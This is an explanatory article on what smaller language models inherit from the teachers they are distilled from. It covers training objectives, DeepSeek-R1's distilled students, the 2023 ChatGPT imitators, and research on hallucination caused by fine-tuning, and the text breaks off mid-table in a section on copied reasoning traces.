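# What Language Models Inherit from the Stronger Models They Are Distilled From: Style, Safety Behavior and Failures

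## What distillation is and how inheritance is measured

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the behavior of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and more capable, and the student is cheaper to run. With language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the teacher commonly writes answers to many thousands of questions, and the student trains on those answers. Developers mostly do this to pass on a skill such as mathematics or programming, but the answers also reflect the teacher's tone, layout and judgment about what to decline, and they sometimes contain mistakes. Finding out which of these the student picks up is hard because training also changes a model in many ways that don't depend on who wrote the training text.

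### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the starting model

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

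A model at this stage, called a "base model", only continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same training method as pretraining on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that earn a reward, for instance for getting the final answer to a math problem right. Distillation usually happens around this point, so the student already has knowledge and habits of its own. The starting model is the student just before distillation, and it is the baseline for judging whether distillation changed anything.

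Distillation was used on image and speech classifiers before it was used on chatbots. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) argued that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers hold much of what it has learned. For example, a classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. On handwritten digits, a large network (the teacher) made 67 test errors and a small one made 146. When the small network (the student) was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities, it made 74. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected one term, though they used the test set to make that correction, which somewhat inflates the figure. The student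 had learned about 3s from the teacher's probabilities on other digits.

### Three training objectives

For language models, the developer can let the student match the teacher's probabilities, train it on the teacher's text, or let the student write and have the teacher score the result. The formulas below follow Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, leaving out an averaging over length. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ for the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token, given the text so far. The usual distance between two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they agree:

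$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Matching the teacher's token probabilities on a fixed set of texts $D$ means minimizing the "forward" KL, with the teacher's distribution in first place:

$$L_{\text{match}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_n D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)\Big]$$

SFT on teacher text needs no probabilities from the teacher. It raises the student's probability for each token the teacher wrote:

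$$L_{\text{SFT}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\Big[-\sum_n \log p_S(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})\Big]$$

In on-policy distillation the student writes $y$, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for that text. Agarwal and colleagues' basic version kept the forward KL. The form that *OPRD* (2026) gives as canonical uses the "reverse" KL, with the two models in the opposite order:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\Big[\sum_n D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)\Big]$$

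Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens are possible. The last three columns show how each objective uses the two sets of probabilities.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push when matching probabilities | Push under SFT if the teacher writes "Canberra" | On-policy score if the student writes this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.30 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.85 |
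| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.60 | −1.10 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |

The forward KL here is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.3)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.6)+0\approx0.37$. The push on each token is the teacher's probability minus the student's, so "Melbourne" does not move. Under SFT the student gets only the one word the teacher wrote. If that word is "Canberra", its probability goes up and everything else goes down, including "Melbourne", on which the two models agreed. One time in five the teacher writes "Sydney", and the student trains toward the error. Averaged over many samples, the SFT pushes are +0.40 for "Canberra", −0.40 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Melbourne", the same as under forward KL. That is why Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a tutorial with experiments, treats the two methods as arriving at the same objective. The equivalence holds only if the samples are unfiltered,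 because keeping only the correct answers trains the student on a different distribution from the teacher's.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes "Sydney" 60% of the time and gets a reward of $\ln 0.2-\ln 0.6\approx-1.10$ each time. The average penalty over its own choices is the reverse KL, about 0.41.

The methods also differ in what they need from the teacher. SFT needs only text, so it is the method open to outsiders. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, use "imitation" to mean distilling from a model when a company sells access to it but hides its next-token probabilities, training data and architecture. The other two objectives need the probabilities and normally a shared token vocabulary. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) treats the shared vocabulary as a fundamental requirement, but Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*,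 worked around it with an estimator that compares models across vocabularies. They found that a teacher's scores alone could pass on a disposition.

Under SFT, the student trains only on text the teacher wrote, so it never trains on its own mistakes. In use, it has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can put it in a position that no training example covered. Such mistakes compound over long outputs. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is more like having a coach grade the beginner's own moves. In one of the lab's examples, the student is asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan and treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalize the tokens that begin this line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which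 is predictable from the reasoning before it.

The teacher's score measures how likely a continuation is, rather than whether it is true. *Backtracking When It Strays* argues that once the student's text has strayed far enough, the teacher can't confidently predict what comes next, so matching it would teach the student to be vague. Still, the method works well enough in practice that developers increasingly use it. Thinking Machines Lab quotes results from the Qwen team at Alibaba, in which a small model trained with this method reached 74.4% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, after 1,800 hours of processor time. RL from a similar start took 17,920 hours to reach 67.6%.

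The choice of objective has its own effect on the student. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), forward KL made the student's token choices more varied and reverse KL made them less varied, regardless of which teacher the researchers used or which model had written the text. If a student's phrasing becomes more repetitive, the objective may be the cause.

### The DeepSeek-R1 family

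In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and six smaller student models distilled from it. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes a long step-by-step text (a reasoning trace) before its answer. Anyone can download all seven models, and researchers have used them heavily since.

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base in stages. It first trained the model on a few thousand example conversations to give it a readable style of reasoning, then used RL on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek sampled a much larger set of answers from the resulting checkpoint and fine-tuned V3-Base on them. A second round of RL added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. For the harmlessness reward, DeepSeek had collected 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe.

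DeepSeek fine-tuned each of the six students on the large set of sampled answers, making two to three passes over it. It used no RL, although it expected RL to improve the students further. The set holds 804,745 examples, averaging 5,355 tokens: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, about 20,500 in science and logic, and 177,812 on general subjects. For the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each prompt, kept only the correct ones, and threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The remaining 200,000 or so, which cover tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, came through the pipeline for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model.

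| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 |
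| R1 itself | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 71.5 |

The reasoning examples DeepSeek used for distillation came from a checkpoint that had not yet had harmlessness training, and many of the other examples came from V3, although DeepSeek describes them all as R1's own and people usually call R1 the teacher. A student that complies with more harmful requests than the released R1 may therefore be faithfully copying the models that produced its examples.

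Researchers need to take the same care with the starting models. Only Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had already been trained as an assistant, including to refuse some requests. The others are base models. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct were both trained from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, so a researcher who compares the two is not comparing the distilled model with its starting point.

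### The measures

Tests of knowledge sort answers into correct ones, wrong ones and abstentions, in which the model declines to answer or admits that it does not know. The accuracy, wrong-answer rate and abstention rate add up to 100%. Accuracy alone can mislead because it does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. For example, a model might get 30% of questions right, get 30% wrong and abstain on 40%. If training makes it answer nearly everything and it then gets 30% right and 65% wrong, its accuracy is unchanged but its hallucinations have more than doubled. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA, so a drop in its figures could in principle mean more errors or more abstentions.

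For safety, the refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and over-refusal is declining harmless ones. XSTest tests for both, using harmful requests and harmless ones that an overcautious model might decline. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, often disguised, that the model complies with.

A model can refuse rarely and still be safe, because it can answer a dangerous question with a warning and no dangerous content. In DeepSeek's own test of 1,120 questions, OpenAI's o1 rejected 50.4% and gave unsafe answers to 9.0%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 3.6% and gave unsafe answers to 10.7%. R1 without its external filter rejected 5.6% and gave unsafe answers to 25.2%.

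That filter can outweigh all other factors in a safety score. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, R1 scored 35.0% for safety alone and 89.3% with the filter, which is part of DeepSeek's online service and does not come with the downloadable weights. DeepSeek attributes much of R1's weakness on HarmBench to copyright-related requests, such as those for song lyrics. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which requests were tested and what filters were in place.

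### What to compare with what

Comparing the student with its starting model shows whether anything changed. Yao and colleagues did this for the R1 students and found that accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 63.2% for Llama-3.1-8B to 47.2% for the student built on it. R1 itself scored 79.0%, so the student became less like its teacher in this respect, probably because the training damaged something.

Comparing a student with its teacher can show that they are similar, but the similarity may have causes other than distillation. Both models may have learned from the same web pages, and many web pages are now written by language models. DeepSeek reports that V3-Base's pretraining data contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add them on purpose. A model trained on such data might sound like ChatGPT even if no one distilled it from ChatGPT.

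Showing inheritance requires changing the teacher while keeping the starting model, prompts and training procedure the same. Suppose a starting model refuses 60% of harmful requests, then refuses 35% after training on teacher A's answers, or 50% after training on teacher B's answers to the same questions. The 15-point gap between the two students depends on the teacher. The 10-point drop they share might come from fine-tuning itself or from something the teachers have in common, and this design cannot separate the two explanations. The more compliant student should also come from the more compliant teacher, and the gap should be larger than the variation between repeated training runs.

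Tang and Yen come close to the ideal. They made teachers with opposite dispositions from the same model and had them answer the same questions. They kept only the questions that every version had answered correctly, so that a difference in correctness could not explain a difference between the students. They used the untrained student as the baseline.

The six R1 students cannot provide this comparison because they all trained on the same set of examples. The closest comparison in DeepSeek's paper uses a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with RL and no teacher. After more than 10,000 steps, it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the version distilled from R1. R1's examples therefore taught the model something it had not found through RL on its own. The experiment does not show whether another good teacher's examples would have taught it the same thing.

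## Open models trained on ChatGPT's answers: style without knowledge

In early 2023, Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of base models. OpenAI was already selling access to strong assistants, so a small team could collect tens of thousands of answers from an assistant and fine-tune LLaMA on them for a few hundred dollars. Several teams did, and in the first results their cheap copies seemed to nearly match the original.

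### Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala

To train Alpaca, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model closely related to ChatGPT, to generate more until they had 52,000, which cost under $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight processors and cost under $100. Five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

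The team was surprised, and acknowledged that its test might be too small and too uniform. It also noticed that Alpaca hallucinated often, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, Alpaca gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city lost that status in 1974. The team later took down its public demo because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

LMSYS released *Vicuna* (2023) just over two weeks after Alpaca. It is a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people post their exchanges with ChatGPT. Training cost about $300. LMSYS claimed that Vicuna reached more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and of Google's Bard, but called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote.

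For that evaluation, LMSYS put 80 questions to each chatbot and had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, compare the answers in pairs and score each out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. But even a model that often fails to follow instructions can look fairly close on this scale. Plain LLaMA-13B, with no training as an assistant, scored 513 against Vicuna's 694 in the same test, or 74%. Vicuna's total also rose from 638 when paired with ChatGPT to 704 when paired with Alpaca, which suggests that GPT-4 was scoring each answer relative to the one it was paired with. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as good as ChatGPT's or better on 45% of the questions. LMSYS also found GPT-4 a poor judge of code and mathematics, two areas where Vicuna was weak.

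There were already signs that the students picked up their teachers' style. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers, like those of its teacher text-davinci-003, were typically shorter than ChatGPT's. LMSYS found Vicuna's answers more detailed and better structured than Alpaca's. Both students were built on LLaMA, but they trained on different prompts, which may also have contributed to the difference.

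*Koala*, a similar model from the University of California, Berkeley, followed in April. Its seven developers released it for academic research only, as a set of changes to LLaMA's weights. In May, they and one more colleague published a paper that was far more skeptical of the approach.

### What the raters liked and what the tests measured

That paper was *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT text. They could collect this text without paying OpenAI because so many people had posted ChatGPT's answers online. Their main dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, combined about 50,000 ShareGPT dialogues with 27,000 answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. They trained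 the models for one pass through the data.

They built a second, much narrower dataset from Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge about people, places and works with Wikipedia entries. The researchers took ten of its question-answer pairs and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones, with answers of only a few words. A student trained on these pairs imitates ChatGPT at a single task.

In the human evaluation, 71 crowd workers compared unlabeled answers from ChatGPT and an imitation model on 255 prompts, with three workers judging each pair. The researchers left out programming questions because crowd workers could not reliably check the answers. Workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more. Adding more imitation data barely changed the ratings, but using a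 larger base model raised them.

To see what the raters were responding to, the researchers measured how closely the students matched ChatGPT's style. ChatGPT's own answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the researchers also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first. The last column shows the result, which is a rough ceiling for the students' scores.

| Measure of style | LLaMA before training | After 20M tokens | After 80M | After 150M | Second ChatGPT answer |
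|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

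The students had fully adopted the confident tone after 20 million tokens, but their use of lists took much longer to approach the ceiling. The list measure has a weakness, since a model that put everything in a list would score 100%. But such a model would not match the length of ChatGPT's answers as well as these students did, and the students' word choice also moved toward ChatGPT's.

Accuracy on Natural Questions went a different way.

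| Imitation data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ShareGPT-Mix (broad) | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions like the test's (targeted) | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation left both students further behind ChatGPT than they had started, while targeted imitation closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA-13B and ChatGPT. Broad imitation did not help on the programming test or the test of academic subjects either. One pair of answers in the paper shows how a rater could miss this lack of improvement. Asked how one family of reinforcement-learning algorithms improves on another, ChatGPT and the student both wrote an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the student's was wrong throughout.

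Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation transfers style but not content. They argued that ChatGPT had learned far more in pretraining than LLaMA had, and that fine-tuning on perhaps a thousandth as much text could not make up the difference. They attributed the actual losses in test scores to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. The scoring supports that explanation, because Natural Questions requires an exact match and a model can lose the point by putting the right fact in a chatty sentence. For the same reason, part of the gain from targeted imitation may come from practice at giving short answers. The 6,000 training questions were new, and training on them probably did more to help the students retrieve facts they had already learned than to teach them the facts in the test.

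The researchers named some weaknesses in their study. ChatGPT might have seen the test questions during pretraining, which would inflate its scores and the apparent gap. They collected data in simple ways, and choosing the questions more cleverly might have produced better results. They also used only supervised fine-tuning, but an imitator could have ChatGPT judge the student's answers and then train the student on those judgments.

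Imitation did reduce toxicity. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw offensive continuations, the students wrote less toxic text than plain LLaMA, and more imitation data reduced it further. The researchers interpret this as inherited safety, because ChatGPT avoids toxic text and the students had learned to abstain in a similar way. The cause is less certain than the decline itself, because plain LLaMA is a base model, and fine-tuning it on polite answers from any source might have a similar effect. Since ChatGPT was the only teacher, the experiment can't show how much depended on its particular standards. The same limit applies in principle to the style results, though there the researchers at least measured how closely the students matched ChatGPT's own answers to the same prompts.

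### Why copying answers can teach guessing

A student that gains no knowledge from its teacher could still be harmless if it admitted what it didn't know. Gudibande and colleagues worried that imitation would instead train the student to make answers up, an argument they took from three earlier writers.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, gave a general version in 2021. In *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, Gao considers a model trained to copy an expert who knows things the model doesn't. The expert acts on that knowledge. The model can't see it, so the best imitation available is to guess the missing information and then act with the expert's confidence. In symbols, if $h$ is the hidden information and $x$ the action, the model learns

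$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Drawing an action from this distribution gives the same result as drawing a guess at $h$ and then acting as if the guess were an observation. The output doesn't show that the model guessed. A model can also know more than its demonstrator, in which case it learns to act as if it knows less than it does.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a talk in April 2023. His example, as The Decoder reported it, was a training question asking for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the model learned that fact in pretraining, the example trains it to state facts it has learned. Otherwise, the example trains it to produce a plausible title without having learned the real one. The answer in the training data is correct in both cases, so checking the data for errors does not help. Whoever writes the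 data would need to know which facts the model has already learned. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output, as in the Alpaca recipe, would hallucinate more for this reason.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explains that the problem arises only when a question requires the model to recall facts, not when it is summarizing a text it has been given or writing a story. If the model lacks the fact, training may lead it to memorize that one answer, which does little harm. But developers want models to generalize from their examples, and such an example teaches a model to answer even when it lacks the facts. Imitation can cause two kinds of error, because the student and the teacher have learned different facts. The student learns to invent answers when it lacks facts the teacher had, and it may also learn to decline questions it could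 have answered because the teacher couldn't.

For example, suppose a teacher model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and says it doesn't know the other 20. The student knows the answers to 40 of those 80 and none of the 20. If it copies the teacher's confidence, it also guesses at the 40 it doesn't know among the 80. If 2 of those guesses happen to be right, the student gives 38 wrong answers.

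| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Student that copies the teacher's confidence | 42 | 38 | 20 |
| Student that declines when ignorant | 40 | 0 | 60 |

The guessing student scores higher on accuracy, 42 to 40. It also declines to answer exactly as often as its teacher, so by that measure it has fully inherited the teacher's caution. But almost half the answers it gives are false. The teacher made no errors for it to copy, so these errors come from the gap between what the two models know.

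Readers of Goldberg's post raised two good objections. One reader cited OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which supervised fine-tuning reduced hallucination below the base model's level. But that comparison covered tasks in which the facts come from a supplied text, and Goldberg's argument excludes such tasks. Another reader asked why fine-tuning that adjusts all of a model's parameters wouldn't teach it the new fact, as pretraining does. After enough training on "Solo", the model does learn the film's title. Experiments were needed to show whether such learning is harmless.

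### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the guessing argument directly. They expected a model to learn a single fallback response for questions it can't answer, namely whichever response does best on average over the unfamiliar questions in its training data. If $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples and $L$ the training loss, the fallback is

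$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x,s)\in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P,s)$$

where $x$ is a question and $s$ its target answer. $P$ does not depend on $x$, so the model gives this response blindly. To find out which questions were unfamiliar, the researchers tested the base model, Llama 2 7B, before fine-tuning it.

One experiment fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions. For questions unfamiliar to the model, the correct answer was always B or C, equally often. For familiar questions, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. On new questions, the fine-tuned model favored the correct letter when the material was familiar, but its predictions drifted toward an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. A model trained with all four letters equally common drifted toward an even split among the four.

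The second experiment, which used trivia questions from TriviaQA, is closer to the problem of imitation. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that response to unfamiliar test questions instead of a wrong answer. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but for random questions, and it abstained at about the same rate whether or not a question was familiar. Examples of admitting ignorance therefore help only when the student itself can't answer the questions. A teacher's abstentions probably help more than random ones, since a small model usually lacks the facts that a large model lacks. But they don't help with the 40 questions in the made-up test that the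 teacher could answer and the student couldn't.

The rewards used in reinforcement learning also changed the fallback. When Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining also lost 3 points, it learned to guess. In the made-up test, the guessing student scores −30 under the first rule and the abstaining student scores 80. Under the second rule they score −90 and −100, so guessing scores higher.

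In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how fine-tuning a model on new facts affects the facts it already knows. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and simple questions about people, places and works. They asked the base model each question with ten different sets of example questions, and recorded its top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers for each set. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct. They then built training sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on questions that appeared in none of the sets.

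The model was slow to learn the unknown facts. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference up to that point. With longer training, the model learned them and its accuracy fell. The extreme case was a model trained only on unknown facts. It answered 95.6% of the questions that PaLM 2-S had reliably got right when the researchers stopped training at the peak, and only 55.8% after 50 passes. Over all the training runs, a straight line fitted the results well:

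$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the set is known and half unknown, learning the known half adds about 3.7 points and learning the unknown half subtracts about 4.2. The same pattern held for kinds of question missing from the training data, so learning where one thing is located could cause a wrong answer about who founded another.

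That answers the objection about adjusting all the parameters, since the model can learn new facts but may lose old ones as it does. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" in a training set that was half unknown. With training stopped at the peak, the ordinary model answered every question and got 43.0% right and 57.0% wrong. The relabeled model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, so overall about 36% of its responses were correct and 22% were wrong. Relabeling therefore reduced correct answers by about 7 percentage points and wrong answers by about 35. This is the same trade-off as in the made-up test, but with a real model. Llama 3's developers later took such findings into account and kept their fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had already learned.

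A conversational answer format seems a likelier explanation than this effect for most of the accuracy the ChatGPT imitators lost on Natural Questions. Gudibande and colleagues trained for a single pass, while PaLM 2-S got worse only after several. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and very different text.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested a real imitation dataset in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first repeated the earlier experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, using training sets of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other facts it had known rose to 93% in the first pass or two and then fell by about 15 points. It stayed stable when the training set held only known facts. They then fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 of Alpaca's examples, which text-davinci-003 had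 written. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak, but only 2.6 points below where the model had started. A judge model chose its answers 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8%. Ordinary imitation data therefore did some damage, though fairly little, and the answers became more appealing, much as in 2023.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested why the damage happens. If a model loses facts because it has learned to guess, any unknown fact should do equal harm. They taught the model the countries of invented places, some with city-like names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes. After 10,000 such facts, the model's score on real places had fallen by 10.3 points with the realistic names and 2.1 with the codes. After a million, it had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and no more than 4 with the codes. Names that mixed the two caused drops in between.

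The explanation they propose is interference. The model represents similar names in similar ways, so an adjustment that ties "Bergadena" to Greece also pulls Milan toward Greece. In a simplified model of memory, the change in the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$, after one training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$, is

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,k_h\rangle$$

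where $\eta$ is the step size, $u_y$ and $u_a$ represent the answers, $\bar u$ is the average answer the model currently predicts, and $k_j$ and $k_h$ represent the two subjects. If the subjects have nothing in common, the last factor is zero and the old fact is safe. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a symptom that fits: newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

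Gekhman co-wrote both papers, and the 2024 one favored learned guessing as the explanation. The newer evidence is convincing for facts the model used to know, but it does not overturn the experiments of Kang and colleagues, which concern questions the model could never answer. Fine-tuning can plausibly both blur old facts and teach the model to answer when it doesn't know the answer.

There are ways to limit the first kind. Kaplan and colleagues briefly trained the model on known facts, saved a copy, and penalized further training for moving the model's probabilities away from the copy's. This is distillation with the saved copy as the teacher. It cut the loss from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Another method was to train only the model's attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text. On the Alpaca data, the model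 trained this way ended with more factual knowledge than it started with, and the judge still preferred its answers to the base model's, though by less than with ordinary fine-tuning. It seems that a student can learn most of an assistant's manner without changing the parts of the network where most of the new facts would go.

### How the 2023 conclusion has held up

The best-known early reply was Orca, which Microsoft researchers released in June 2023. They trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on millions of answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 that explained their reasoning, because they thought short answers gave a student model little to copy except style. They reported that Orca did much better than Vicuna on reasoning tests but remained behind GPT-4. Orca's training examples were richer than Vicuna's, but there were also far more of them, so the comparison alone doesn't show whether richness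 or quantity mattered more.

Later, the 32-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek distilled from R1 did far better at competition mathematics than the same base model trained with reinforcement learning alone. This shows that imitation can transfer capability, which Gudibande and colleagues had not ruled out. They had claimed that closing the gap would take either better base models or an "unwieldy amount of imitation data". DeepSeek had both a better base model and far more data, about 4.3 billion tokens, which is nearly 29 times the most that the 2023 study used. Its examples also focused on mathematics and code, with wrong answers filtered out, so they are closer to the targeted imitation that worked in 2023 than to a broad sample of ChatGPT's conversations.

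Developers now use distillation routinely. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba built six of its smaller models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, by distilling larger ones. It first trained the students on text the teachers had written, with and without visible reasoning, and then used on-policy distillation. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) calls distillation from a larger to a smaller model a common way to transfer reasoning, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) calls it a dominant low-cost route to "specialized capability". *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), for example, distilled a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into students of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in experiments mainly on mathematics.

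Besides changing the amount of text, these methods can use the teachers' probabilities, because Alibaba owns the teachers. Someone imitating ChatGPT in 2023 could not see its probabilities. In experiments that used distillation during pretraining, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that stronger teachers did not always produce better students, and that a weak teacher could sometimes help a stronger student.

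The 2023 conclusion has held up best for factual knowledge. A student can learn a mathematical method from a few hundred thousand examples and apply it to new problems, but learning the capital of Tanzania does not help it with the capital of Mongolia, and a training set covers only a small share of the facts a user might ask about. The R1 students fit this pattern, since the one built on Llama-3.1-8B reasoned well but lost 16 points on TriviaQA. For factual knowledge, the base model still matters more than the teacher. The warning about evaluation also holds, because raters who can't check an answer tend to reward a confident and tidy one.

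The sharp distinction between style and capability has held up less well. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes protecting a model from imitators by altering the style of its output, and reports that copying even surface features, such as word choice and layout, significantly affects what a student model can do. In 2023, a numbered list mostly changed how an answer looked, but when a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, the layout of that writing can affect whether it reaches the right answer.

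## Models trained on copied reasoning: form and content

Gudibande and colleagues found that the models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 picked up its style but little of its knowledge. Student models trained on copied reasoning traces do improve at mathematics, sometimes by tens of points, so it is less clear that they copy only style. A trace has a recognizable form, in which the model restates the problem, tries an approach, stops at a word like "Wait", checks its work and tries something else. It also has content, the particular numbers and deductions. Several groups have tried to separate the effects of form and content by damaging traces in controlled ways and training students on the result.

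### Damaged traces

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces with correct answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team. They then trained fresh copies of the Instruct model on altered data. To change the content, they used traces that had reached wrong answers, replaced digits with random ones, or deleted sentences containing words such as "wait". To change the structure, they used another model to split each trace into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other traces. The structural changes left the worked solution after each trace intact.

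| Training traces | Average of four math tests (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
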